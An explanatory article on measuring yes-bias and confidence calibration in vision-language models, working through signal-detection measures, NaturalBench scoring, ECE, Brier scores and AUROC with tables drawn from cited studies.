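Scoring models with signal detection can change which one looks better. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 18 open models pairs of photographs side by side and asked whether the main animal in both was the same individual. The photographs came from catalogues of whale sharks, beluga whales, hyenas, leopards and zebras, and half the pairs showed the same individual.

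They prepared three sets of pairs using DINOv2, a model that measures how similar two images are. In the easy set, photographs of the same animal look alike and photographs of different animals don't. The random set ignores appearance. In the hard set, photographs of different animals look alike and photographs of the same animal don't. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | d', easy | d', random | d', hard | c, random | Accuracy, random (%) |
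|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.29 | 0.66 | −0.76 | −1.32 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 1.28 | 0.52 | −0.25 | +0.15 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.34 | 0.44 | −0.40 | −1.34 | 54.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.95 | 0.12 | −0.09 | −1.99 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.09 | 50.0 |

On random pairs, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was more accurate than the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B but had a lower d'. The smaller model's d' and c imply that it said yes to about 95% of the pairs showing one animal and 84% of those showing two. The larger model's figures are about 54% and 34%. If each model kept its d' but had a neutral criterion, the smaller one would get about 63% right and the larger one 60%. The smaller model's estimate depends more on the equal-width assumption, because its rates are far from 50%.

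LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna always answered yes, so its answers contain no information about the animals, even though 50% were correct. Seventeen of the 18 models leaned towards yes. None reached a d' of 0.7 on random pairs, so they would still be poor at the task without the lean.

The negative values in the hard set mean that a model said yes more often to pairs showing different animals than to pairs showing the same one. A lean towards yes can't cause that, because it affects both kinds of pair alike. The models were evidently judging by resemblance, which gave the wrong answer in this set. MegaDescriptor, a specialist system that compares images and has no language model, also fell to −0.97 on the zebras.

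Rayeed and colleagues found that most models' c became more negative as the pairs got harder, which they interpret as a failure to become more cautious. But the threshold may have stayed the same while the pairs changed, as with the POPE splits. They acknowledge that they used only one wording, so the lean towards yes could come partly from the prompt.

### What moves the criterion

If d' and c measure different things, a change that only makes a model more inclined to say yes should move c but not d'. Evidence from language models without images largely supports this. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Some prompts stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising that share from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average, and whenever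 c moved, it moved towards answering "AI". The same change moved d' by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. Swapping the order of the two options moved c by 0.78 and d' by 0.16.

Many of the models gave the same answer to nearly every text. In the 14 comparisons where both answers remained common, c changed reliably in all 14 and d' in only three.

The models didn't adjust to the stated share by the right amount. Raising it from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge would raise its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Before the assistant training, all six models moved too little, by 0.18 to 1.40. Afterwards, five of them moved too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. Telling a vision-language model that half the answers are no may therefore change its lean, but the size of the change has to be measured.

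Laubrock also found that a low d' in the answers doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the AI texts from the human ones with a median d' of 1.35 to 3.70, depending on the kind of text, while many of the models' own answers had a d' near or below zero. A vision-language model could likewise have the information that an object is absent and fail to use it in its answer.

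A lean can also be a preference for a particular word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked language models whether using a tool was wise in a particular situation, then asked some of the same questions in reverse, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?" A model that is cautious about acting should say no to the first question and yes to the second, while one that just prefers the word "no" will say it to both. Of 16 models tested this way, four mainly preferred the word "no", and the other 12 were cautious about acting in either wording.

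The same check works for images, with questions like "Is there a dog?" and "Is the dog missing?" Suppose c is −0.6 with the first wording and +0.2 with the second, after recoding answers to the second so that "no" counts as saying the dog is there. The average, −0.2, is the lean towards reporting a dog. Each value differs from that average by 0.4, which is the preference for the word "yes". This works best if d' is similar for both wordings, because a model may also have trouble understanding the reversed question.

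The criterion can change between releases of a model. On their main test, Dong and colleagues found that one release of Mistral-Small-24B was too reluctant to act and another was too quick to act, although both have the same number of parameters.

### Two images, two questions

*NaturalBench* designs its test so that a model that always gives the same answer fails. Each item has two similar images and two questions. The answer to the first question is yes for one image and no for the other, and the answers to the second question are reversed. The test also has multiple-choice items with the same structure.

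The researchers looked for pairs of photographs whose captions had been confused by two image-matching models, CLIP and BLIP-2. ChatGPT then wrote questions that distinguish the captions, and the researchers kept an item only if two people agreed on every answer. The English version has 7,600 questions, each paired with one image, and 5,800 of them are yes/no questions.

Question accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right for both images. Image accuracy is the share of images for which it gets both questions right. Group accuracy is the share of groups for which it gets all four answers right. A model that always answers yes gets 50% ordinary accuracy but zero on these three scores.

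The first four columns of this table are reported results, in per cent. The last is the share of questions for which a model gave the same answer to both images. It equals twice the difference between ordinary accuracy and question accuracy, because a repeated answer is right for exactly one of the two images:

| | Accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy | Same answer for both images |
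|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 | 59 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 31 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 25 |
| Humans | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 6 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B repeated its answer on 59% of the questions and got both answers wrong by swapping them on only about 2%. The models tested in 2025 still repeated their answers far more often than people did.

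A model may give the same answer to a question about two images even though its probabilities differ between them. Suppose the probability of yes minus the probability of no is 0.7 for the image where yes is correct and 0.3 for the other. The model answers yes both times because both values are above 0, but a threshold of 0.5 would make both answers correct. *NaturalBench* measures how often this happens by choosing a separate threshold for each question, image or group so that the model gives each answer equally often. Question accuracy rose from 38.6% to 86.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 65.0% to 94.0% for GPT-4o. Group accuracy rose from 14.4% to 49.7% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 40.5% to 75.6% for GPT-4o.

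Part of this gain comes from the task becoming easier. Once a model has to give different answers for the two images, guessing gets both right half the time, up from a quarter. For groups, there are six ways to choose which two of the four answers should be yes, so guessing succeeds 16.7% of the time, up from 6.3%. But the tuned scores are still far above chance, so many of the identical answers weren't caused by a failure to see the difference between the images.

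The tuned scores can't predict how well a model would do in use. Choosing the thresholds requires knowing that the answer is yes for exactly one of the two images, while a user normally asks one question about one image. *NaturalBench* notes that the procedure departs from the original task. Different items can also need different thresholds, some above zero and some below, so a single threshold might not achieve the same gain. Threshold tuning is still useful for diagnosis because it separates models that rank the two images correctly from models that don't.

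### Towards yes on objects, towards no on attributes

The direction of a lean can depend on the kind of question. Pham and Schott first asked whether an object was in the image, then asked about the color, material or shape of objects that were there. Each kind of question had equal numbers of yes and no answers. These are the ranges of yes-rates across four ways of choosing the negatives:

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Yes-rate on objects | Yes-rate on attributes |
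|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 92–93% | 38–45% |
| LLaVA | 58–68% | 41–51% |
| InstructBLIP | 55–66% | 34–39% |

All three models answered yes too often on questions about objects and, in nearly every case, too rarely on questions about attributes. For InstructBLIP with random negatives, the accuracies and yes-rates imply a d' of about 2.2 and a c of −0.2 on objects, compared with 1.3 and +0.4 on attributes. The model was worse at judging attributes than objects, and its lean changed from yes to no.

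The annotations may explain some of the "no" answers. In one example, a model asked whether a fence is made of iron replies that it is made of metal. The annotations list both materials, so the reply counts as a miss, though it isn't clearly wrong. The models are also older, and newer ones may behave differently.

Combining the two kinds of question would have hidden both leans. InstructBLIP's overall yes-rate with random negatives was 43%, which suggests a mild preference for no. Adjusting the model to say yes more often to correct for this would have increased its false alarms about objects, where it already said yes too often.

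## Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

Counting yes and no answers shows whether a model is biased toward yes or no, but users also need to know how much to trust each answer. This requires a confidence score for every answer, so that confidence can be compared with how often the answers are correct.

### Three sources of confidence

The first source of confidence is token probability. For a yes/no question, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" gives the probability of yes. Confidence is that probability if the model answers yes, and one minus that probability if it answers no, so it is never below 50%. For example, if the probability of yes is 12%, the model answers no with 88% confidence.

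Confidence in a longer answer has to be averaged over its tokens. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) used the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities of all n tokens and takes the nth root. Erol notes that this works poorly for yes/no questions because it mixes the model's confidence in the answer with its confidence in the wording. Suppose a ten-token reply starts with "No" at a probability of 60%, and the other nine tokens have 99% each. The geometric mean is 94%, although the model was close to saying yes.

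The second source is a percentage that the model outputs as text. Zhang showed each model its answer and asked for a number from 0 to 100. This method works even when a company doesn't release token probabilities. However, 4% to 11% of the replies contained no number, and the numbers in the rest tended to cluster at multiples of ten.

The third source is agreement among repeated answers. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, took the model's most likely answer, sampled ten more from the model's probabilities, and counted how many agreed with the first. For a one-word answer, this only estimates the token probability, and it takes more computation than reading that probability directly. A model with a 70% probability of yes will answer yes about seven times in ten, but any number from four to nine would be unsurprising. Agreement is more useful when the model reasons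 first, because the reasoning may nearly determine the answer. The token probability can then be near 100% even if another run would have reached the opposite answer.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026). The diagram goes back to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler, according to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025).

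The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose one bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%, and another has 40 answers with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 75%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The first bin is overconfident and the second is underconfident, but both gaps increase the ECE because it ignores their direction.

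The Brier score, which dates from 1950, needs no bins. *CUAAudit* (2026) used it for vision-language models that judge whether a computer task is done or not done, and it applies to yes/no questions in the same way:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the probability of yes for question i, and y_i is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Comparing the model's confidence in its answer with whether that answer was right gives the same score, because switching from yes to no changes p_i to 1 − p_i and y_i to 1 − y_i. Lower scores are better, and a model scores best on average by reporting its actual probability.

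ECE and the Brier score can disagree about which model is better. On a test with equal numbers of yes and no questions, a model that always answers yes with 50% confidence has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident has an ECE of 0.09 and a Brier score of about 0.10. The second model is far more useful, although its calibration is worse.

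The AUROC can isolate whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which neither of the previous measures does. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The worked examples of signal detection instead used the AUROC to compare questions whose answer is yes with questions whose answer is no, so those values aren't interchangeable with these.

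### Stated confidence in different types of model

The broadest test of stated confidence in vision-language models comes from Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* They asked models to reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. They compared three types of model: ordinary instruction-following models such as GPT-4.1, models that reason in text such as o1, and two models that can also use images while reasoning, o3 and o4-mini. These are some of the results on MMMU-Pro, which has questions from many academic subjects, and MathVision, which has mathematical problems with diagrams:

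| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy (%) | MMMU-Pro: ECE | MathVision: accuracy (%) | MathVision: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 0.047 | 56.0 | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 | 0.174 | 52.4 | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 0.245 | 51.0 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 0.321 | 43.0 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8 | 0.392 | 40.8 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7 | 0.496 | 24.9 | 0.660 |

Less accurate models have more room to be overconfident, which explains part of the pattern. But o3 and o1 were almost equally accurate on MMMU-Pro, and o1's calibration error was five times as large as o3's.

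o3's average confidence was lower on MathVision, the harder test. A model's average confidence differs from its accuracy by at most the ECE, so o3's average was between 69% and 78% on MMMU-Pro and between 45% and 67% on MathVision. By contrast, if GPT-4.1 was overconfident in every bin, its average was about 97% on both tests, even though its accuracy was 22 points lower on MathVision.

Xuan and colleagues credit reasoning with images for the better calibration. They may be right, but they tested only two such models, both closed and from OpenAI, so some other part of the training could explain it. *VMMU* (2025), which tests models on questions in Vietnamese, also found o3 the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.18, and GPT-4.1 the worst, with 0.48.

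Images made calibration worse even when the problem stayed the same. When Xuan and colleagues presented mathematical functions as pictures instead of formulas, the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 0.008 to 0.353, and that of o3 rose from 0.075 to 0.088.

Newer models still give wrong answers with high confidence, at least on text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Sol judged whether texts contained particular kinds of error and gave a probability for each verdict. On average across five kinds of error, it was at least 90% confident in 88% of all its verdicts and in 69% of its wrong ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.157.

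### Comparing the three sources

Ding, Ni and Bi compared the three sources on three open models and three sets of questions, using 500 to 550 questions from each set. They reduced every confidence to "confident" or "not confident" and measured alignment, the share of answers that were either right and confident or wrong and not confident. These are the averages over the three sets, in per cent:

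| Model | Stated with the answer | Stated afterwards | Token probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61 | 48 | 67 | 55 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40 | 33 | 75 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-16B | 40 | 37 | 65 | 68 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that token probability and agreement are more reliable than stated confidence, which tends to be too high. But the comparison wasn't equal, because they used separate questions with known answers to choose the cutoffs for token probability and agreement but didn't adjust stated confidence this way.

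A model can also score high alignment by doubting every answer, if most of its answers are wrong. When Ding and colleagues told LLaVA that its answer was probably wrong, it stopped expressing confidence in any of its answers. Its alignment on the three sets was 90%, 58% and 68%, which should equal its error rates. Measuring confidence by agreement across repeated answers gave 90%, 71% and 67%, so on the first and third sets this method did no better than doubting every answer.

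When Qwen2.5-VL was asked for its confidence after answering, its confidence matched correctness less well on two datasets and changed little on the third. On Dyn-VQA, which needs outside knowledge, the share of answers that were wrong but confident rose from 14% to 67%. Ding and colleagues suggest that models tend to affirm what they have already said. A bias towards yes could contribute, because asking a model whether it is sure is itself a yes/no question.

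Another method with the same weakness, P(True), shows the model its own answer and measures the probability that the model will call it true. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) tested this method on POPE with five models. Nearly all the answers fell in one high-confidence bin, although only about half were right, and the average ECE was 0.493. When confidence was measured with classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, ECE was as low as 0.029. ECE therefore depends on how confidence is measured as well as on the model.

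### When nearly every answer has 99.9% confidence

Erol compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in a compressed 4-bit form, with SmolVLM2-500M, which has only half a billion parameters. The models answered 2,000 questions from VQA v2 and captioned 2,000 COCO photographs, with these results:

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questions | 55.6 | 99.9% on average | 0.443 |
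| SmolVLM2-500M, questions | 47.8 | spread over several bins | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions | 91.0 | always above 90% | 0.087 |
| SmolVLM2-500M, captions | 92.2 | mostly 37% to 63% | 0.431 |

Qwen2.5-VL was extremely overconfident on the questions. Its confidence was in the top bin for every caption too, but its ECE was low there because the task was easier, which brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. The low ECE doesn't mean that the model was better at estimating its chance of being correct.

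SmolVLM2 appeared badly underconfident about its captions, partly because of how correctness and confidence were measured. A caption counted as correct if it shared at least one content word with a reference caption. A caption's confidence was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is low whenever there are several good ways to continue a sentence. Erol points out both problems.

Erol also concludes that Qwen2.5-VL's confidence on the questions was useless for picking out mistakes. Any cutoff below 99.9% would indeed have accepted every answer. But a reliability diagram can't show differences within a bin, where answers with higher probabilities might still be right more often. Zhang measured the AUROC of token probability on POPE, and the same model scored 0.71, though from only 167 readable answers.

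The two models also show that a better-calibrated model can have a stronger yes-bias. Erol took objects or details that each model had correctly identified and asked "Is it true that [answer] is NOT shown in this image?", where the right reply is no. On images from VQA v2, SmolVLM2 replied yes in 98 of 100 cases, although it had the lower calibration error on the ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-VL replied no in 49 of 100 cases. The wording is awkward, and a model may fail to process the "not", so these replies don't measure yes-bias alone.

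### How well confidence picks out mistakes on POPE

On POPE, token probability ranks right answers above wrong ones fairly well for most open models. Zhang measured an AUROC of 0.85 for LLaVA-NeXT, 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 0.80 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.66 for Idefics3-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B was the exception at 0.54, barely better than chance. Stated confidence typically scored 0.55 to 0.65, and rewording the request changed Qwen3-VL-8B's score by up to 0.06.

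*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results for four other models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. For each model, the study used 1,000 POPE questions, half of which the model answered correctly, and seven ways of estimating confidence. On ordinary images, the median AUROC was 0.73 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.75 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 0.78 for InternVL3.5-2B and 0.80 for Molmo2-4B.

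The paper's main finding is that someone can alter images so that the model gives the same answers but is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. This supports the title's claim that the answer doesn't determine the confidence, so an evaluator has to measure the two separately. The same confidence estimates worked moderately well on ordinary photographs, so the finding doesn't show that confidence is uninformative there.

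Models can also be confidently wrong when they answer no. Zhang found only 11 questions across three benchmarks that Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B all answered wrongly with high confidence even though blurring the relevant part of the image hardly affected their output. In the POPE examples among them, all three models denied with more than 99% confidence that a visible object was present. Evaluators should check the labels before drawing conclusions from such cases, since label errors make up a larger share of confident mistakes than of other mistakes. Still, *VL-Calibration* (2026), which trains models to report better confidence, manually reviewed relatively confident wrong answers and found that most came from nonexistent or misperceived visual details.

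### Opposite errors can cancel out

A pooled ECE can be zero even when the confidence is wrong for every answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half with yes and half with no, always with 80% confidence. Its yeses are right 65% of the time and its noes 95%:

| Answer given | Number | Confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 500 | 80% | 325 (65%) | 15 points overconfident |
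| No | 500 | 80% | 475 (95%) | 15 points underconfident |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 800 (80%) | none |

All the answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero. Calculated separately, the ECE is 0.15 for the yes answers and 0.15 for the no answers. The Brier score is 0.16. If the model gave its yes answers 65% confidence and its no answers 95%, the Brier score would improve to 0.1375, but the pooled ECE would still be zero.

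In both of these opposite errors in confidence, the model overestimates the probability of yes. When it answers yes, it gives yes a probability of 80%, but the right answer is yes 65% of the time. When it answers no, it gives yes a probability of 20%, but the right answer is yes only 5% of the time. Both probabilities are 15 points too high. A reliability diagram with the probability of yes on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, would show this because the noes appear in the left half and the yeses in the right half.

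A split like this occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues found that, when GPT-6 Sol checked texts for statements that their sources didn't support, it flagged 28.8% of the sound texts and missed 5.9% of the faulty ones. There were 1,732 sound texts and 943 faulty ones, so its verdict was right about 64% of the time when it flagged a text and 96% when it didn't. It gave the two verdicts about equally often, so if it had been 80% confident in every verdict, its pooled ECE would have been close to zero.

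Pooling can hide differences between other kinds of questions too. *UniJev* (2026) describes a model with an accuracy of 79.2% and an average confidence of 75.3%, so it looks slightly underconfident. On image questions, about half of its answers had a confidence of 90% to 95%, and nearly all of those were right. On text questions, the few answers with more than 95% confidence were right only 70% of the time.

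### A calibrated model can look overconfident on negative questions

To find out whether a model is too sure of itself when the right answer is no, it may seem natural to select the negative questions and compare accuracy with confidence. That comparison can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives yes a probability of 0.2 on 100 questions, of which 20 have the answer yes, and 0.65 on another 200, of which 130 do:

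| Probability of yes | Answer given | Confidence | Right answer is yes | Right answer is no | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No | 80% | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.65 | Yes | 65% | 130 | 70 | 65% |

The confidence equals the accuracy in both rows, so the ECE is zero, whether the evaluator pools the answers or separates yeses from noes.

There are 150 negative questions, 80 from the first row and 70 from the second. The model gets the 80 right and the 70 wrong, so its accuracy is 53%. Its average confidence is (80 × 0.80 + 70 × 0.65) / 150, or 73%, so it appears overconfident by 20 points. On the 150 questions whose answer is yes, it gets 130 right, or 87%, with an average confidence of 67%, so it appears underconfident by 20 points.

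Both gaps come from selecting only negative questions. Every yes to these questions is wrong, so the selection keeps the 70 wrong yeses and removes the 130 right ones that justified the 65% confidence. A user can't make this selection, because someone who already knew the answer was no wouldn't need to ask.

The model has a yes-bias, since it answers yes to 200 of the 300 questions when yes is correct for only 150. But lowering its confidence would make it less well calibrated, and changing its 200 uncertain yeses to noes would replace 70 mistakes with 130. Changing those answers might still be worthwhile if false alarms do much more harm than misses, but poor calibration would not be the reason to do it.

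### The few studies that separate yes from no

Studies that report calibration separately for yes and no are rare, and the clearest example groups the questions by their true answer. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, used recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route. The two have slightly different maps, so a phrase like "the parked van" may mean different things to them. Qwen3-VL-8B had to judge whether both people understood a phrase in the same way. There were 13,077 phrases, and the right answer was yes for 72% of them. These are the results with and without the maps:

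| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE, all | ECE, true answer yes | ECE, true answer no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.4% | 86.3% | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.235 |
| With both maps | 73.7% | 91.2% | 0.174 | 0.094 | 0.403 |

A high ECE on questions whose true answer is no doesn't establish a calibration problem. The perfectly calibrated model in the example above would score 0.41 on those questions and 0.41 on the others. That is slightly higher than the 0.403 that Li, Gatt and Poesio take as strong evidence that the maps made the model confidently wrong when the answer was no.

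The overall ECE does establish a gap between confidence and accuracy, and the other figures show that it affects both answers. With both maps, the model answered yes 72.7% of the time. It was right on 82.2% of the questions whose answer was yes and 51.8% of those whose answer was no, which implies that its yeses were right 82% of the time and its noes 53%. Its confidence averaged 91.2% overall. Since no confidence can exceed 100%, the average must have been at least 88% for the yeses and at least 68% for the noes. The model was therefore overconfident by at least 6 points when it said yes and at least 15 when it said no. Its noes were less reliable than its yeses, although grouping by the true answer had drawn attention to the wrong yeses.

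*HalLoc* (2025), which trains a detector for hallucinated words, calculates calibration errors for positive and negative labels but averages them into one figure. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) describes the more general approach of dividing inputs into groups and checking calibration in each. An obvious way to group yes/no questions is by the model's answer, and an evaluator who has logged the probability of yes for every question needs no further data to do this.

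### Reporting calibration by the answer given

Calibration should be reported separately for yeses and noes, with the error rates for each true answer beside it. For the two invented models above, that gives the following table, in per cent:

| | Yeses: confidence | Yeses: right | Noes: confidence | Noes: right | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% confident throughout | 80 | 65 | 80 | 95 | 27 | 7 |
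| Perfectly calibrated | 65 | 65 | 80 | 80 | 47 | 13 |

The first four columns show whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct, and the last two show its error rate on each kind of question. The calibrated model has the higher false-alarm rate, so neither set of figures can replace the other.

The AUROC also needs to be computed separately for yeses and noes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that it is an average over pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and that the two answers in a pair can be the same or different. Suppose the first model gave all its yeses 65% confidence and all its noes 95%. Its pooled AUROC would be 0.73, about as high as the lowest of their medians on POPE. But the AUROC among the yeses alone would be 0.5, because right and wrong yeses would all have the same confidence.

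Splitting the answers leaves fewer in each bin, and small bins inflate the ECE. For a perfectly calibrated model, a bin of 50 answers with 80% confidence will show an average gap of about 4.5 points between confidence and accuracy by chance alone. With a few hundred answers of each kind, four or five bins are safer than ten, and each point in the diagram should have a margin of error. It also helps to check that the result holds with different bins, as Liu and colleagues did with 10 and 15 bins of equal width and of equal size.

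The report should also state how many of the questions had the answer yes, because calibration, like the share of yeses that are right, depends on the mix. Suppose that on a balanced test, yeses given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. If in actual use only one in twenty of the objects asked about is present, and they are as easy to recognise as before, the odds fall to 4 to 19. Only about 17% of those yeses would then be right, although the model's confidence in them would still be 80%.

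## Finding out why a model leans towards yes

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to about 90% or more of the questions on HallusionBench, SugarCrepe and Winoground in tests by Chan and colleagues. On POPE, Jayakumar and Thilak found that it answered yes to only 41% to 45% of the questions. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar POPE yes-rate of 43%, and *Socratic Questioning* (2025) reports 42% to 44% for a LLaVA-1.5 model.

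Differences in method explain only a small part of the gap. When Chan and colleagues ran POPE themselves, they got a yes-rate of 53.2%, about ten points higher than in the other studies but still at least 36 points lower than on those three tests. A habit of saying yes regardless of the question can't be the whole cause, because it would produce similar yes-rates on every test.

Chan and colleagues' accuracies and yes-rates imply how often the model said yes to each kind of question, in per cent:

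| Test | Yes, when the answer is yes | Yes, when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 98.8 | 92.0 |
| HallusionBench | 92.0 | 88.2 |
| SugarCrepe | 99.6 | 84.5 |
| NaturalBench | 95.9 | 75.5 |
| POPE, adversarial | 90.1 | 25.7 |
| BEAF | 91.7 | 20.4 |
| MME | 71.3 | 13.3 |
| POPE, random | 90.1 | 9.3 |

A single threshold could still produce all these rows if the yes/no margin mostly reflects how well the words of the question match the image. Winoground's wrong captions contain the same words as the right ones in a different order, so they match almost as well. The name of a random absent object matches badly. MME asks whether a photo shows De Bataaf in Winterswijk, a landmark whose name may mean little to the model, so the match may be weak even when the answer is yes. This is only a hypothesis. If it is right, recorded margins should be higher for wrong Winoground captions than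 for many correct MME statements.

Researchers have looked for deeper causes in what a model expects from language alone, where its attention goes, and how it turns what it sees into an answer. Training is another candidate. One kind of fine-tuning doubled LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate on POPE, from 43% to 86%, according to *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*

### Taking the image away

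If the question's words alone produce the yes, the model should still say yes without the image. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) tested this by replacing photographs with a black image and asking whether a statement followed from it. Accuracy fell to chance, and the model tended to say that the statement did follow and to describe things that weren't in the image, in one case a person washing dishes at a sink.

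Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* that the result depends on what replaces the image. They asked yes/no questions about findings in chest X-rays, then replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered no whenever they gave an answer. But a cat photo doesn't show pneumonia, so no is correct, and the answer is weak evidence of how the model leans on questions about X-rays.

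Without an image, Qwen3-VL-32B said yes to 30.5% of the questions and MedGemma-1.5-4B to 8.1%, while Gemma-4-26B declined them all. MedGemma-27B-text, a text-only model from the same family as MedGemma-1.5-4B, said yes to 92.6%. A text-only model is therefore a poor guide to how a vision-language model will answer without an image, even when both are from the same family.

Some models refuse to answer when there is no image, which complicates the test further. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-32B and two other models never refused a question for lack of an image, while Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. The yes-rate without an image should therefore be reported with the number of refusals. It also helps to record the probability of each answer, as *Seeing is Believing* (2026) does with blank images, because a yes with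 a probability of 51% is much weaker evidence of an expectation than one with a probability of 99%.

Swapping the image for another real one avoids most of these problems. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 48% to 54% of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, and 22% to 26% when it didn't. The models were therefore using the image, though not very reliably.

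LLaVA-Med-7B never changed a correct answer, because it answered yes to every question it answered at all. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct and 13.6% when it didn't, so its answers barely followed the image either. But it answered yes to only 8.4% of the questions about findings. A model that makes little use of the image can therefore lean towards either yes or no.

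### Prior knowledge or trust in the text

When a model's answer contradicts the image, the model may be relying on what it learned in training or on a false statement in the prompt. In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 300 sets of questions in which the image, the prompt and common knowledge each point to a different answer. In one case, the image shows a drone with eight propellers, the prompt says it has six, and drones usually have four. The model's choice among the three numbers indicates which source it followed.

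Before this test, the model has to pass two checks. It must answer correctly when all three sources agree, and it must give the usual answer when it gets only a question about the object, with no image. Lu and colleagues tested 11 open models, which passed both checks on 94% to 98% of the sets. These are the shares of answers that followed each source for seven of them, in per cent:

| Model | Image | Prompt | Prior knowledge |
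|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.7 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9 | 1.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9 | 6.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2 | 13.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9 | 39.6 | 42.5 |

All 11 models followed prior knowledge more often than a false prompt. Within the Qwen3-VL family, larger models were much less likely to follow a false prompt. Reliance on prior knowledge fell less with size and was highest in the 4-billion-parameter model.

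The share attributed to prior knowledge may be too high. Option A is the usual answer in both conflict tests and the correct answer in both checks, so a model that always chose A would pass the checks and appear to rely entirely on prior knowledge. The checks also don't establish that the model can count eight propellers, and if it can't, guessing four is a reasonable response to poor vision.

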